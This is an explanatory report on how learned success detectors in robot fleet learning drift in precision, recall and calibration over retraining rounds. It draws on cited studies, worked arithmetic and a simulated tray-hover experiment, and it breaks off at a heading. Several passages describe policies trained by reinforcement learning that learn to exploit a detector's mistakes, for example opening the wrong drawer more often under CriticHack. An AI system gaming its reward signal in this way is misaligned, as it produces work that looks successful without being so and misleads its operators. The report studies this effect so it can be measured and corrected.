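# How Robot Success Detectors Lose Accuracy Across Repeated Rounds of Fleet Retraining

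## What a success detector does in a fleet learning loop

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share one policy, the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In fleet learning, the robots record their attempts at tasks, and the operator trains a better policy for all of them on these recordings, called episodes. Training usually requires knowing which episodes succeeded, and paying people to watch thousands of videos is expensive. Research teams therefore increasingly use a success detector, a model that takes in an episode and outputs whether the robot achieved the task, as a yes-or-no verdict or a score.

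A success detector's error rates can change as a fleet keeps learning. Each retraining changes the policy, so the detector has to classify episodes unlike the ones its developers built it on, and nothing in the loop raises an alarm if its error rates change. The harm this does depends primarily on which parts of the loop use the detector's verdicts.

### One round, and four uses of the verdict

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a working loop of this kind in *Learning While Deploying*. They put a pretrained policy on 16 dual-arm robots and gave the fleet eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea, which takes a robot three to five minutes. A central learner mixed the new recordings with older data, updated the policy and periodically sent the new version back to the robots. The shared policy reached an average success rate of 95%. The reward is 1 when an episode ends in success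 and 0 otherwise, so the learner receives one bit about each episode's outcome, which either a person or a detector can supply.

With a detector in place, one round runs like this:

1. The operator deploys the current policy to every robot.
2. The robots attempt their tasks and record each episode.
3. The detector labels each episode a success or a failure.
4. The training program either keeps only the accepted episodes (those that the detector labels a success) or converts the verdicts into rewards.
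5. The learner retrains the policy on the result.
6. The operator redeploys, and the next round starts.

In real systems, these steps overlap. Wang and colleagues' learner, for instance, updates continuously while the robots work. Even so, the policy that produces each batch of episodes has already learned from the detector's verdicts on the previous one.

The most obvious use of the detector's verdict is to choose training data. When a policy learns by imitating accepted episodes, accepting a failed episode (a false success) gives the policy a failure to imitate, while rejecting a successful one only loses a good example.

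The detector's output can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more frequent. A failure that the detector labels a success then receives the same reward as a real success, so the policy can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Some systems use the detector both to set the reward and to end the episode. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards under policy training, describes the recipe used with Robometer, a general-purpose robot reward model. Each time step carries a penalty of 1 minus the model's progress prediction, which is a number between 0 and 1. Once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, the penalty is zero and the episode ends.

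*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) provides partial evidence of how much detector error a robot system can tolerate. In the systems it studied, a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text and outputs text) issues commands one at a time, and a detector's verdict ends each command. The experimenters corrupted verdicts at random with probability 10%, 30% or 50%. At 10%, performance rose slightly. At higher rates, wrong "success" verdicts hurt performance badly, probably because the system moved on to the next command with the last one unfinished. Wrong "failure" verdicts did moderate damage, but the experiment probably understates the harm they would do in practice. The artificial errors were independent from moment to moment, so a missed success had a good chance of being caught at the next check, whereas a real detector that misses a success once may keep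 missing it.

Finally, operators use the share of accepted episodes to report the fleet's success rate. If the detector's errors change, the reported rate changes too, even if the robots perform as well as before. Published evaluations do not always isolate the detector's errors. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that AutoEval, a system for evaluating robot policies without people, compares its whole pipeline with human evaluation but never tests its success classifier separately.

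### What goes in and what comes out

Success detectors are one of several kinds of judge. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 judges: people, written rules, learned models, and signals from inside the policy itself. It found that the easier a verdict is to get and the earlier it comes, the less a high score indicates about the task. A written rule such as "the cube is inside the box" is easy to check and exact in a simulator, which stores the cube's position. A real robot has only its sensor readings, so fleets use learned models.

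The simplest learned success detector is a small classifier for one task or setting. It takes in camera frames and outputs a probability of success, and its developers train it on episodes that people have labeled. It can work very well under the conditions in its training data, but moving the camera or changing the task usually requires labeling more episodes.

Because of that cost, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) treated success detection as visual question answering in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They cut each episode into eight-frame clips and attached a templated question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" Human raters supplied the answers. The team then trained the visual layers of Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer yes or no, and left its language layers frozen. For robot tasks, they counted an episode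 as a success if the first clip got a "no" and the last clip a "yes". They reported a gain over purpose-built detectors on unfamiliar episodes, with new wording or new camera views, but did not expect one on familiar episodes.

A current version of the idea is RoboJev, an open model that Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, fine-tuned on 52,598 episode records. It takes in the instruction, ten frames spread over the episode and the last frame of any extra camera. The model computes a raw score z for each of two possible answers, true and false, and converts the pair into a probability of success:

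p = exp(z_true / T) / (exp(z_true / T) + exp(z_false / T))

Here T is a constant that Chen fitted on held-out data (0.9 in the released model), and the formula omits two offsets of about 0.0001. An episode counts as a success if p is at least 0.5. Chen estimates the computing cost at about $0.19 per 1,000 episodes, excluding video handling, which is a reason to use the detector instead of paying human raters.

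Progress and reward models instead estimate how far along the task is, how good the result looks on a scale from 1 to 5, or how much time remains. They become success detectors when someone sets a threshold. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an earlier fleet method by Ghasemipour and colleagues, who train a model to predict the number of steps left until the goal and build both the reward and the success detector from that prediction. An error in the prediction can therefore affect both the reward and the success judgment at once.

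A task can also be far along without being done. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods and noted that a common test of progress models checks only whether scores rise over time in successful videos. A dummy model that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time gets a perfect 1.000 on this test. A threshold on such a score would accept any episode that lasted long enough.

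### Counting the errors in a fleet of 10,000 episodes

In a hypothetical example, a fleet records 10,000 episodes in one round, and half of them truly succeed. The detector accepts 95% of these successes and 10% of the failures.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| True failure | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,250 | 4,750 | 10,000 |

Four quantities describe how well the detector works:

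- Recall is the share of true successes that the detector accepts: 4,750 / 5,000 = 0.95.
- The false acceptance rate is the share of true failures that it accepts: 500 / 5,000 = 0.10.
- Precision is the share of accepted episodes that truly succeeded: 4,750 / 5,250 = 0.905.
- Calibration is the agreement between the detector's score and how often episodes with that score succeed. If 100 episodes score about 0.8, around 80 of them should be successes.

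Precision is the most important measure for a policy that imitates accepted episodes, because it is the share of good examples in the training set. It is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, which is the share of failures that the detector accepts. In this fleet, 9.5% of accepted episodes are failures and the detector accepts 10% of failures, but these figures are close only because half the episodes succeed. Precision changes with the success rate even if the detector's recall and false acceptance rate stay the same.

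The operator normally has only the bottom row of the table, the reported success rate, which is 52.5% when the true rate is 50%. To fill in the rows above, someone has to know what really happened in at least a sample of the episodes. Without that sample, the operator can't detect a fall in precision.

A stricter threshold or question usually lowers the false acceptance rate but also lowers recall. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case from Gumbsch and colleagues, who used a vision-language model with no task-specific training on a simple can-moving task. With a generic instruction, the model accepted 26.1% of failures. After the researchers optimized the instruction on three demonstrations, it accepted none on the same clips, but its recall fell to 68.8%. That tradeoff might suit a fleet with plenty of episodes, but it could leave a fleet that rarely succeeds with too little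 training data.

Benchmarks often combine recall and the false acceptance rate into balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the detector labels correctly. Random guessing scores about 0.5. The invented fleet's detector has a balanced accuracy of (0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.925.

### How accurate detectors are in 2026

Real detectors do much worse than that on unfamiliar recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues assembled 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two in simulation, and kept the original outcome labels. About three quarters of the failures were not staged. The team ran 13 detectors: six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for general robot work, and five fine-tuned to detect robot failures.

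The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 across sources. If its errors split evenly between the two classes, it would accept 1,150 failures in the invented fleet instead of 500, and its precision would be 0.77.

Scores vary widely around the average, depending on the task. Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model in the test, scored 0.95 on a source of everyday tabletop tasks but 0.58 on contact-heavy assembly, where the robot must seat, twist or align small parts. None of the 13 models scored above 0.60 on assembly. Detectors do well when they can judge the outcome from which object moved where, but perform close to chance when it depends on whether two parts made contact.

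FailBench's abstract also reports a "systematic bias toward predicting success" when the evidence is ambiguous. The claim comes from reading the reasoning traces of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and the appendix states that the inspection followed no fixed protocol, covered a small share of the errors and supports no statistical claim. The traces are still suggestive. One leaves unresolved whether a toy is in a drawer or just at its opening, yet ends with a verdict of success. There is also a little quantitative evidence, since Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of 30 scripted failures in the main run and 13 in another. However, two of the fine-tuned detectors have the opposite bias and answer "failure" to nearly everything. RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures in one source and 28 of the 30 successes. Its published accuracy of 0.806 came from a test set in which about 80% of the episodes were failures,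 so a constant "failure" would have scored almost as well. A bias toward "success" in general-purpose models is therefore plausible, and it would be the more harmful direction for a fleet, but nobody has established it as a rule.

All five fine-tuned detectors scored below the general models they were built from. Two of the gaps, 0.002 and 0.003, are small enough to count as ties, and the other three range from 0.04 to 0.09. Fine-tuning can still help a fleet. Guardian, one of the two ties, clearly beat its base model on the two sources from its own developers (0.74 against 0.58, and 0.85 against 0.56) but scored lower on the other eleven combined. Chen's results follow the same pattern. On 268 held-out episodes from the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in RoboJev's training data, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 episodes from labs and robots absent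 from the robot-specific training data, RoboJev scored 78.2% and its base model 79.4%. A fleet that judges its own robots can train its detector on similar data, so fine-tuning should help, at least in the first round.

Newer general models still lose accuracy on unfamiliar episodes. In Chen's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% on the SO-101 episodes and 77.8% on the unfamiliar set, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.8% and 79.1%. The comparison with RoboJev is rough because these two models received four frames per episode while RoboJev received ten, both supplied some of RoboJev's training labels, and Chen, the sole author, had looked at the test sets during development. Ranking episodes is easier than judging each one correctly. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models and general models on 1,117 real-robot videos. When some of the better models ranked the episodes, the top tenth had about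 twice the share of full successes found in a random sample. None of the 27 could indicate that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

Calibration is also worse on unfamiliar episodes. Chen measured it by sorting episodes into ten score bands and averaging the gap between the score and the actual success rate. RoboJev's gap was 0.032 on the SO-101 and 0.148 on the unfamiliar set, where its scores were often too low. A threshold of 0.5 that works on one set of episodes can therefore reject successful episodes in another.

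Only part of the detector's fall from 95.2% to 78.2% can come from moving it somewhere new, because GPT-6 Astra, which Chen did not fine-tune on either set, drops almost as far. The second set is probably harder to judge.

Drift is a change in a detector's precision, false acceptance rate, recall or calibration from one round to the next. It can come from the surroundings, as when the light changes, somebody bumps a camera or the operator opens a new site. It can also come from retraining, which changes how often the policy succeeds, how it moves and how it fails. This report is about drift caused by the policy. Keeping the cameras and lighting constant does not prevent it, because the loop produces it each time the policy learns something.

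## When precision rises and when it falls as the policy changes

If a detector's recall and false acceptance rate stay the same, its precision rises as the policy improves, because fewer failures are left for it to accept. Let s be the true success rate, R the recall and F the false acceptance rate. Of N episodes, sN succeed, and the detector accepts sRN of them. The other (1 − s)N fail, and the detector accepts (1 − s)FN of those. Precision is therefore:

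precision = sR / (sR + (1 − s)F)

In the hypothetical fleet of 10,000 episodes, with s = 0.5, R = 0.95 and F = 0.10, the detector had a precision of 0.905. If retraining raises the success rate to 0.9 and R and F don't change, precision rises to 0.855 / 0.865 = 0.988, and the number of false successes drops from 500 to 100.

### How much worse the detector has to get

The condition for a fall in precision is easier to see in odds, the ratio of a probability to its complement. Dividing accepted successes by accepted failures gives:

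precision / (1 − precision) = [s / (1 − s)] × [R / F]

Precision therefore falls from one round to the next only if F/R grows by a larger factor than the odds of success. When s rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the odds of success rise from 1 to 9, so F/R has to grow more than ninefold for precision to fall. If recall stays at 0.95, the detector would have to accept more than 90% of failures, up from 10%.

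The table works this out for several success rates. Its last column gives the false acceptance rate at which precision would be 0.905 again.

| True success rate | Accepted episodes | False successes | Precision | F that gives precision 0.905 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,700 | 800 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 5,250 | 500 | 0.905 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 6,950 | 300 | 0.957 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 8,650 | 100 | 0.988 | 0.90 |

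So policy improvement alone does not lower precision. However, high precision in a late round is weak evidence that the detector is good, because a detector that accepts every episode has precision equal to the success rate, which is 0.90 in the last row.

The margin also depends on how fast the policy is improving. When a policy's success rate goes from 0.90 to 0.91, its odds of success rise by only 12%, and a rise in F from 0.10 to 0.113 is enough to cancel that gain. A fleet whose success rate has leveled off has no margin, so any increase in F/R lowers precision.

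### Harder tasks and new sites

The simplest cause of falling precision is harder work for the fleet. Once a policy is good at its tasks, the operator usually adds more difficult ones or opens a new site, and the success rate drops. At a success rate of s = 0.2, the same detector has a precision of 0.70, so three in ten accepted episodes are failures.

Precision falls further when the detector is weaker. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) reports false positive and false negative rates of around 20% for a scripted detector that used a sock's shape and area to judge a real sock-folding task. With R = 0.80 and F = 0.20, precision is 0.97 at s = 0.9 and 0.80 at s = 0.5, but only 0.50 at s = 0.2. A fleet just starting to learn the task would therefore imitate as many failures as successes. The team also trained a classifier on 200 human demonstrations and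 about 700 hand-labeled robot attempts, but its validation error was still about 15%.

Setting a minimum accuracy before deployment doesn't solve this, because accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to precision at a different success rate. *AutoEval* (2025) fine-tunes a success classifier on roughly 1,000 labeled images of each scene and deploys it only if its accuracy exceeds 95%. A classifier that misjudges 5% of successes and 5% of failures would have a precision of 0.95 at s = 0.5 but 0.83 at s = 0.2. These figures assume that its error rates stay the same, which may not hold in a new scene, and *AutoEval* collects new images for each one. A new site can lower s and worsen R and F at the same time.

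A fleet-wide average can hide low precision on a new task. Suppose half of the 10,000 episodes come from an old task with s = 0.9 and half from a new one with s = 0.2. Overall precision is 0.92, higher than when the fleet started. But the new task produces 400 of the 450 false successes and has a precision of only 0.70, so the policy learns it from the least precise success labels in the fleet.

Some training methods deliberately shift toward difficult cases. In one experiment in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) started later rounds from scenes where the policy had earned low rewards. This is a sensible way to find what the policy still needs to learn, but it can lower the success rate of the collected episodes even while the policy improves. In the formula, s is the success rate of the episodes the detector judges, which can differ from the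 rate in a standard test.

### When more of the failures look like successes

A frozen detector's false acceptance rate, F, can change from round to round because it is an average over the kinds of failure the policy makes, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a detector accepts 2.5% of dropped objects and 40% of near misses. If 80% of failures are drops and the rest are near misses, F is 0.10. If retraining eliminates most of the drops, so that 80% of the remaining failures are near misses, F rises to 0.325, although the detector still accepts the same share of each kind.

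Whether precision then falls depends on how much the policy improved. If s rose from 0.5 to 0.9, precision still rises, from 0.905 to 0.963. If s rose only to 0.6, precision falls to 0.81.

In practice, precision could plausibly rise or fall. In a simulated tray-placement task, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that after learning, the detector accepted 50.0% of the remaining failures in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor, compared with 31.1% without learning. But success rose from 66.8% to 97.0%, and these accepted failures became rarer overall. Training on a detector's output can also make the kinds of failure it accepts a larger share of all failures. In *CriticHack*, executions that opened the wrong drawer rose from about 17% to about 34% of failures, while task success also rose.

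*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly the mix of failures can change. It used an AI agent to write small programs that sort failed simulated episodes by type of failure. The programs correctly classified 94% to 97% of the original policy's failures, depending on the benchmark. After one round of policy retraining, the same programs classified only 54% to 72% correctly, and revising them raised their accuracy to between 93% and 96%.

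The biggest drop, from 97% to 54%, came on a benchmark of long household tasks where the policy's success rate had risen only from 23% to 29%. The odds of success rose about 1.4-fold, so precision would fall if F/R grew by more than that. These programs read the simulator's state and sort episodes that have already failed, so their errors are not false acceptances. But the result shows that the failures can change a lot while the success rate barely changes, a combination that can lower precision.

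Zhang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning in LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, with rewards that came only from a learned success detector. They measured the detector's errors against the simulator's own record of success. During the first 300 to 350 updates, the policy's success rate rose from roughly 0.55 to 0.70. The detector's recall stayed near 0.98, but its false acceptance rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.30.

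F/R therefore grew about 3.8-fold while the odds of success grew only 1.9-fold. According to the formula, precision should have fallen from 0.94 to 0.88. Zhang and colleagues describe it as staying at about 0.85 to 0.9, which is roughly consistent with that estimate. They measured success on held-out scenes and the detector's rates on training episodes, so an exact match is unlikely. The policy kept improving throughout, despite the extra false successes.

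After about 300 updates, the success rate stopped rising and eventually declined, and precision dropped sharply. Another run with a similar detector ended after 200 updates. The detector's false acceptance rate reached about 0.35, but its precision stayed above roughly 0.85 and the policy improved steadily.

Precision did fall during training in this case, and it dropped sharply once the success rate no longer made up for the higher F, which fits the condition above. But this was a single long run in simulation, with continuous updates instead of separate fleet rounds. Because the policy was learning from the detector's verdicts, the rise in F could come from harder remaining failures, from the policy exploiting the detector, or from both.

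### Successes the detector rejects

Recall needs separate attention because precision barely changes when recall falls. Suppose a retrained policy succeeds 90% of the time but moves in an unfamiliar way, and the detector's recall drops from 0.95 to 0.60. With F still at 0.10, precision falls only from 0.988 to 0.982. But the reported success rate is just 55%, so an operator who relies on it could conclude that the policy is mediocre and go back to an older one.

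Low recall on a new strategy can also stop it from spreading. Suppose 20% of successes use a new grasp, and the detector accepts 30% of these successes but 95% of those with the old grasp. The new grasp then makes up about 7% of accepted successes. If the next policy reproduces that mix and both grasps work equally well, its share falls to about 2% in the next round. Each round multiplies the ratio of new to old successes by 0.30 / 0.95.

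If we ignore false successes, the new grasp would have to succeed more than three times as often as the old one to keep its share, which is impossible if the old grasp already works half the time. The effect could be stronger in reinforcement learning, because a rejected success gets the same reward as a failure, so the policy learns to avoid the grasp that produced it.

No published study appears to have tracked a detector's recall on a new strategy across retraining rounds, so this mechanism is supported only by arithmetic. The closest study is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained one detector on 5,000 episodes from a single policy with about 45% success, and another on the same number of episodes split between that policy and one with about 70% success. Recall was close to 0.98 for the detector trained on both policies, but only 0.7 to 0.8 for the one trained on the weaker policy alone.

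The low-recall detector also failed to improve the policy, whose success rate stayed around 0.5. Its precision was about 0.8, similar to the other runs', and it accepted only 10% to 20% of failures, so judging it by that acceptance rate would have been misleading.

It's less clear that unfamiliar strategies caused the low recall. The detector missed about a quarter of the policy's successes, even though the policy in this run never got much better than the one that produced the detector's training episodes. Training on one policy may simply have produced a worse detector. Both detectors had the same number of training episodes, though, so the variety of policies probably mattered.

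One counterexample is a bowl-placing task in which all of the human demonstrations approached the bowl from the left. The initial policy rarely tried the right side, but the detector accepted the attempts that worked. Reinforcement learning made the right-side grasp the policy's regular behavior, and success on the real robot rose from 51.7% to 83.3%.

The detector here was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general vision-language model that Zhang and colleagues had not fine-tuned on the task, so it had not learned to expect a successful robot to come from the left. A detector fine-tuned on a fleet's own early successes could learn this, and is probably more likely to reject new strategies. One example isn't enough to confirm this, and a general model might still reject other strategies, for instance if the new motion hides the object from the camera.

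### What happens to the scores

A detector's scores also become miscalibrated when the success rate changes. Suppose the gripper hides part of a cup at the end of an episode, so the video is ambiguous. The episode is more likely to be a success if the robot succeeds nine times in ten than if it succeeds twice in ten. A detector calibrated at s = 0.5 doesn't adjust for this, so its scores become too low as the policy improves and too high when the fleet moves to a harder task.

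Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out a correction based on Bayes' theorem. The odds that an episode succeeded, given its video, are the odds of success before anyone sees the video multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a video is among successes than among failures. If the likelihood ratio stays the same, only the prior odds need replacing:

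new odds = old odds × [s_new / (1 − s_new)] / [s_old / (1 − s_old)]

Suppose a detector's developers calibrated it when the policy's success rate s was 0.5, and it now gives a score of 0.80, which corresponds to odds of 4. If s has risen to 0.9, the odds become 4 × 9 = 36 and the corrected score is 36 / 37 = 0.97. If it has fallen to 0.2, the odds become 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the corrected score is 0.50.

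The correction leaves the ranking of episodes unchanged, so it doesn't help the detector tell successes from failures, but it does change the appropriate threshold. An operator who wants to accept every episode that more likely succeeded than not should accept original scores above 0.10 at s = 0.9, but only those above 0.80 at s = 0.2. The correction can't repair scores of exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying the odds has no effect on them. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) likewise notes that an answer to which the model gives zero probability stays at zero.

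An operator often doesn't know the new success rate. One estimate uses the share of accepted episodes, a, which equals sR + (1 − s)F. Solving for s gives:

s = (a − F) / (R − F)

In the hypothetical fleet, this correction turns the reported 52.5% back into the true 50%. Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the scores themselves. It starts from the old success rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new rate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

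Both methods were tested on artificial data with a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method based on accepted shares gave an estimate of 18.1% and the iterative method gave 14.7%. Correcting the classifier's scores with the iterative estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%.

All of this assumes label shift, in which the proportions of successes and failures change but each group looks as it did before. The assumption is reasonable when a developer calibrates a detector on a balanced sample and then deploys it on the same policy. It is much less reasonable after retraining, because a new strategy changes what successes look like and learning changes which failures remain. The old likelihood ratios may therefore no longer apply.

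The correction can then do harm. If a hard-to-spot failure gets a score of 0.60 from a detector calibrated at s = 0.5, correcting for s = 0.9 raises that score to 0.93. The estimated success rate can also be wrong. Suppose the policy still succeeds half the time, but its failures now look more like successes and F has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. The detector accepts 62.5% of episodes. An operator who still assumes F = 0.10 would wrongly conclude that the success rate has risen to 62% and precision has risen to 0.94, when the success rate is still 50% and precision has fallen to 0.76.

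*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* makes a weaker assumption that would suit robots better. It divides each class into unknown subclasses and lets their proportions change, which could cover a fleet whose near misses become more common relative to its drops. It would still not cover a strategy or type of failure absent from the detector's training data. Its experiments used synthetic and remote sensing data, and nobody seems to have tested such corrections on a robot success detector through several rounds of retraining.

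It is safer to treat label shift as a hypothesis to be tested. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) does this for loan defaults. It uses the observed default rate to test whether a change in prevalence is consistent with the miscalibration, and it also considers other causes. Before correcting any scores, a fleet operator could similarly have people label a sample of new episodes and check whether R and F still match their old values.

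## How a better policy leaves failures that are harder to detect

A frozen detector can start to miss a larger share of failures even if nobody trains the policy on its verdicts. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift. As the policy learns, the mix of failures that reach the detector changes. The detector still gives the same verdict on the same image, but the images it misjudges make up more of the remaining failures.

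The false acceptance rate depends on the mix of failure types, and the same averaging applies within a single type. The share of one type that the detector accepts, c, is an average over the situations in which that failure occurs:

c = Σ d(x) · a(x)

Here x is a situation at the end of an episode, such as a cube held 1 cm above a tray. The share of these failures that end in x is d(x), and the probability that the detector accepts x is a(x). Freezing the detector keeps a(x) constant, but retraining the policy changes d(x), which changes c.

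The argument that c will rise, and not fall, goes like this:

1. An untrained policy fails in many ways. Most of its failures look nothing like a success, so the detector rejects them.
2. Training on successful episodes concentrates the policy's behavior around what works. Failures that are far from a success become rare.
3. The failures that remain lie near the boundary of success, where a centimeter can separate a failure from a success.
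4. A camera image often doesn't show that centimeter, so the detector accepts more of what is left.

It is plausible, but not guaranteed, that a better policy leaves failures that are harder to detect. Training could also remove the near misses first and leave gross failures, such as a robot that freezes halfway, so whether c rises has to be measured.

### The tray experiment

Guan and colleagues measured this effect in a simulator, where a robot arm puts a 4 cm cube into a tray. An attempt succeeds if the cube rests on the tray floor and the gripper has let go. They track one type of failure, the hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube more than 6 mm above the tray floor.

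The detector is Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model. It receives the final image from a low camera in front of the tray and a question about whether the robot completed the instruction. It accepts the attempt if it gives "yes" a probability of at least 0.5.

The policy is a script with a few random settings, including where to move the cube, how far to lower it and whether to open the gripper. At the start, it fails to open the gripper on a fifth of the attempts aimed at the tray, which produces many hovers. In each round, the script makes 100 attempts in new scenes. The training program keeps the attempts that the simulator confirms as successes and refits the distributions of the settings to those attempts.

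The detector scores every attempt, but this training does not use its verdicts. The policy therefore cannot learn to exploit the detector, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a rise in false successes.

One control never updated the policy, and the other refitted it to all attempts, successful or not. Guan and colleagues ran each condition with 20 random seeds and pooled the five rounds after the first, which gives 10,000 attempts per condition. The percentages below are averages over seeds.

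| | No learning | Refit to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Share of hovers accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Share of hovers below the tray rim | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training cut the number of undetected hovers by more than 80% but raised the share of hovers that the detector accepted by 18.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 28.1).

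The interval is wide because the trained policy rarely hovers, with only 4 to 15 hovers left in each seed. The detector accepted a larger share of hovers than it did without learning in 14 seeds, a smaller share in five and the same share in one.

### What the tray rim hides

The tray's rim is 2 cm above its floor. If the gripper holds the cube above the rim, the low camera shows a gap under the cube. If the gripper holds it below the rim, the tray's front wall hides the gap, and the picture looks much like a successful placement.

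An earlier run of the same design, which Guan and colleagues report separately, shows how strongly the detector's verdict depends on height:

| Height of cube above tray floor | Share of hovers, no learning | Share of hovers, trained | Accepted, no learning | Accepted, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 cm | 19% | 36% | 92% | 95% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 cm | 13% | 16% | 76% | 79% |
| 2.0 to 2.5 cm | 17% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
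| 2.5 cm or more | 51% | 34% | 1% | 0% |

At every height, the detector accepts hovers at nearly the same rate for both policies. The main change is that the lowest hovers, which it almost always accepts, rose from about a fifth of all hovers to more than a third.

The main run gives a rough estimate of how much the change in hover height raised the acceptance rate. Without learning, the detector accepted 86% of hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. Applying those rates to the trained policy's hovers gives an expected acceptance rate of 48%. The actual rate, pooled over seeds, was 49%, so the change in height accounts for nearly all of the increase. This check could miss a difference in how the detector treats the two policies' hovers, because a two-way split by height is coarse and the trained policy left only 175 hovers.

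To test the role of the rim directly, Guan and colleagues ran a separate probe in 40 scenes. The robot held the cube at two heights above the rim and two below it, with two horizontal positions at each height. The detector accepted none of the 160 high hovers and 148 of the 160 low ones. When they showed it the same low hovers from other cameras, it accepted none from an overhead view and all 160 from an oblique view. This failure is therefore hard to detect only from certain viewpoints.

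The researchers designed this probe because their original test had missed the problem. That test included hovers, but only ones above the rim, and the detector rejected all 32 of them. Under the study's rules, this combination of detector, task and camera counted as having no blind spot. Yet in later runs that did use the detector's verdicts to select training data, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted. A fleet operator could easily make the same mistake, because a test set that covers every named type of failure looks complete even if it has only the easy examples of one type.

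### Fewer missed failures, but a larger share missed

To keep the good news and the bad news apart, Guan and colleagues use a simple identity:

m = b · c

In this formula, b is the share of attempts that end in a given kind of failure, c is the share of those failures that the detector accepts, and m is the share of all attempts that are accepted failures of that kind. If the set includes every kind of failure, c is the detector's false acceptance rate.

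Over 10,000 attempts each, the pooled counts are:

- Without learning, 1,592 hovers × 31.2% accepted = 497 missed.
- After training on true successes, 175 hovers × 49.1% accepted = 86 missed.

Hovers became 9.1 times rarer while the share accepted grew 1.6-fold, so missed hovers became 5.8 times rarer. (The percentages differ slightly from the seed averages in the first table because seeds with more hovers count for more here.)

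An operator can use the failure rate b to judge whether the policy needs more training. The number of missed failures per attempt, m, determines how many bad examples enter the training data, or how many customers receive a badly packed box. The chance that the detector misses a failure when one happens, c, is the relevant number if the operator uses the detector as an alarm.

Because c can't exceed 1, m is never larger than b. After training, only 1.75% of attempts were hovers, so even a detector that accepted every hover would have missed less than the 4.97% missed before training. As with precision, the danger is greatest when the policy barely improves, because then almost nothing offsets the rise in c.

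The number of missed hovers also depends on how many attempts the robots make. If an operator saw the success rate reach 97% and responded by running six times as many attempts, there would be slightly more missed hovers than at the start.

A high c also distorts what engineers learn about the remaining failures. Suppose they study only the attempts the detector rejected. The detector rejected 89 of the trained policy's 175 hovers, and only nine of those 89 were below the rim. The engineers would conclude that about 10% of the remaining hovers are below the rim, when the true share is 52%. They would have little reason to suspect the rim or move the camera.

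### How much of the shift comes from learning

The refit-only control used no information about success and left the success rate at 66.7%, but the detector's acceptance of hovers still rose by 10.3 points. Training on true successes added another 8.6 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 15.8). So more than half of the total increase could come from the refitting procedure rather than from a better policy.

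Commanded heights fall mostly for a mathematical reason. The script's initial heights are spread evenly between 4 and 50 mm, but the refitted distribution is log-normal, which is skewed and puts more weight on low values. Guan and colleagues calculate that a single ideal refit would raise the share of commanded heights below 20 mm from 35% to 41%. Repeated refitting lowered the average further, from 26.9 mm in the first round to 23.8 mm in the last.

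Selecting true successes clearly changed how many hovers remained, but it is uncertain whether selection itself also changed their height. The share of hovers below the rim was 6.9 percentage points higher than in the refit-only control, but the interval, −0.7 to 14.6, includes zero.

Two design choices probably also contributed to the result. The script draws the height from the same distribution whether or not it later opens the gripper. If successful placements tend to be low, fitting to them also lowers the height in attempts where the gripper stays closed, even though no hovers enter the training data. The fitting procedure also caps the probability of opening the gripper at 98%. The trained policy reached that cap in every round and seed, so it kept holding the cube in about 2% of its attempts at the tray, which accounts for much of the remaining hover rate.

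A neural policy may have neither feature. Guan and colleagues say that if removing the cap or separating the two heights eliminated the effect, they would have to narrow the explanation. They ran a pilot with a diffusion policy, a neural network that generates movements by removing noise step by step. The pilot couldn't test the mechanism because it used one seed and a different task, and only three of its 132 initial failures were hovers.

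The main result also covers only one detector, one task and one camera. The researchers revised the experiment's protocol after seeing earlier results and reused the earlier seed numbers, so they don't count it as an independent confirmation. The experiment does show that a policy can improve greatly, without any influence from the detector, while the detector misses a larger share of a specific type of failure. It remains unknown how often this happens with the neural policies that real fleets use.

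### The same pattern in language models

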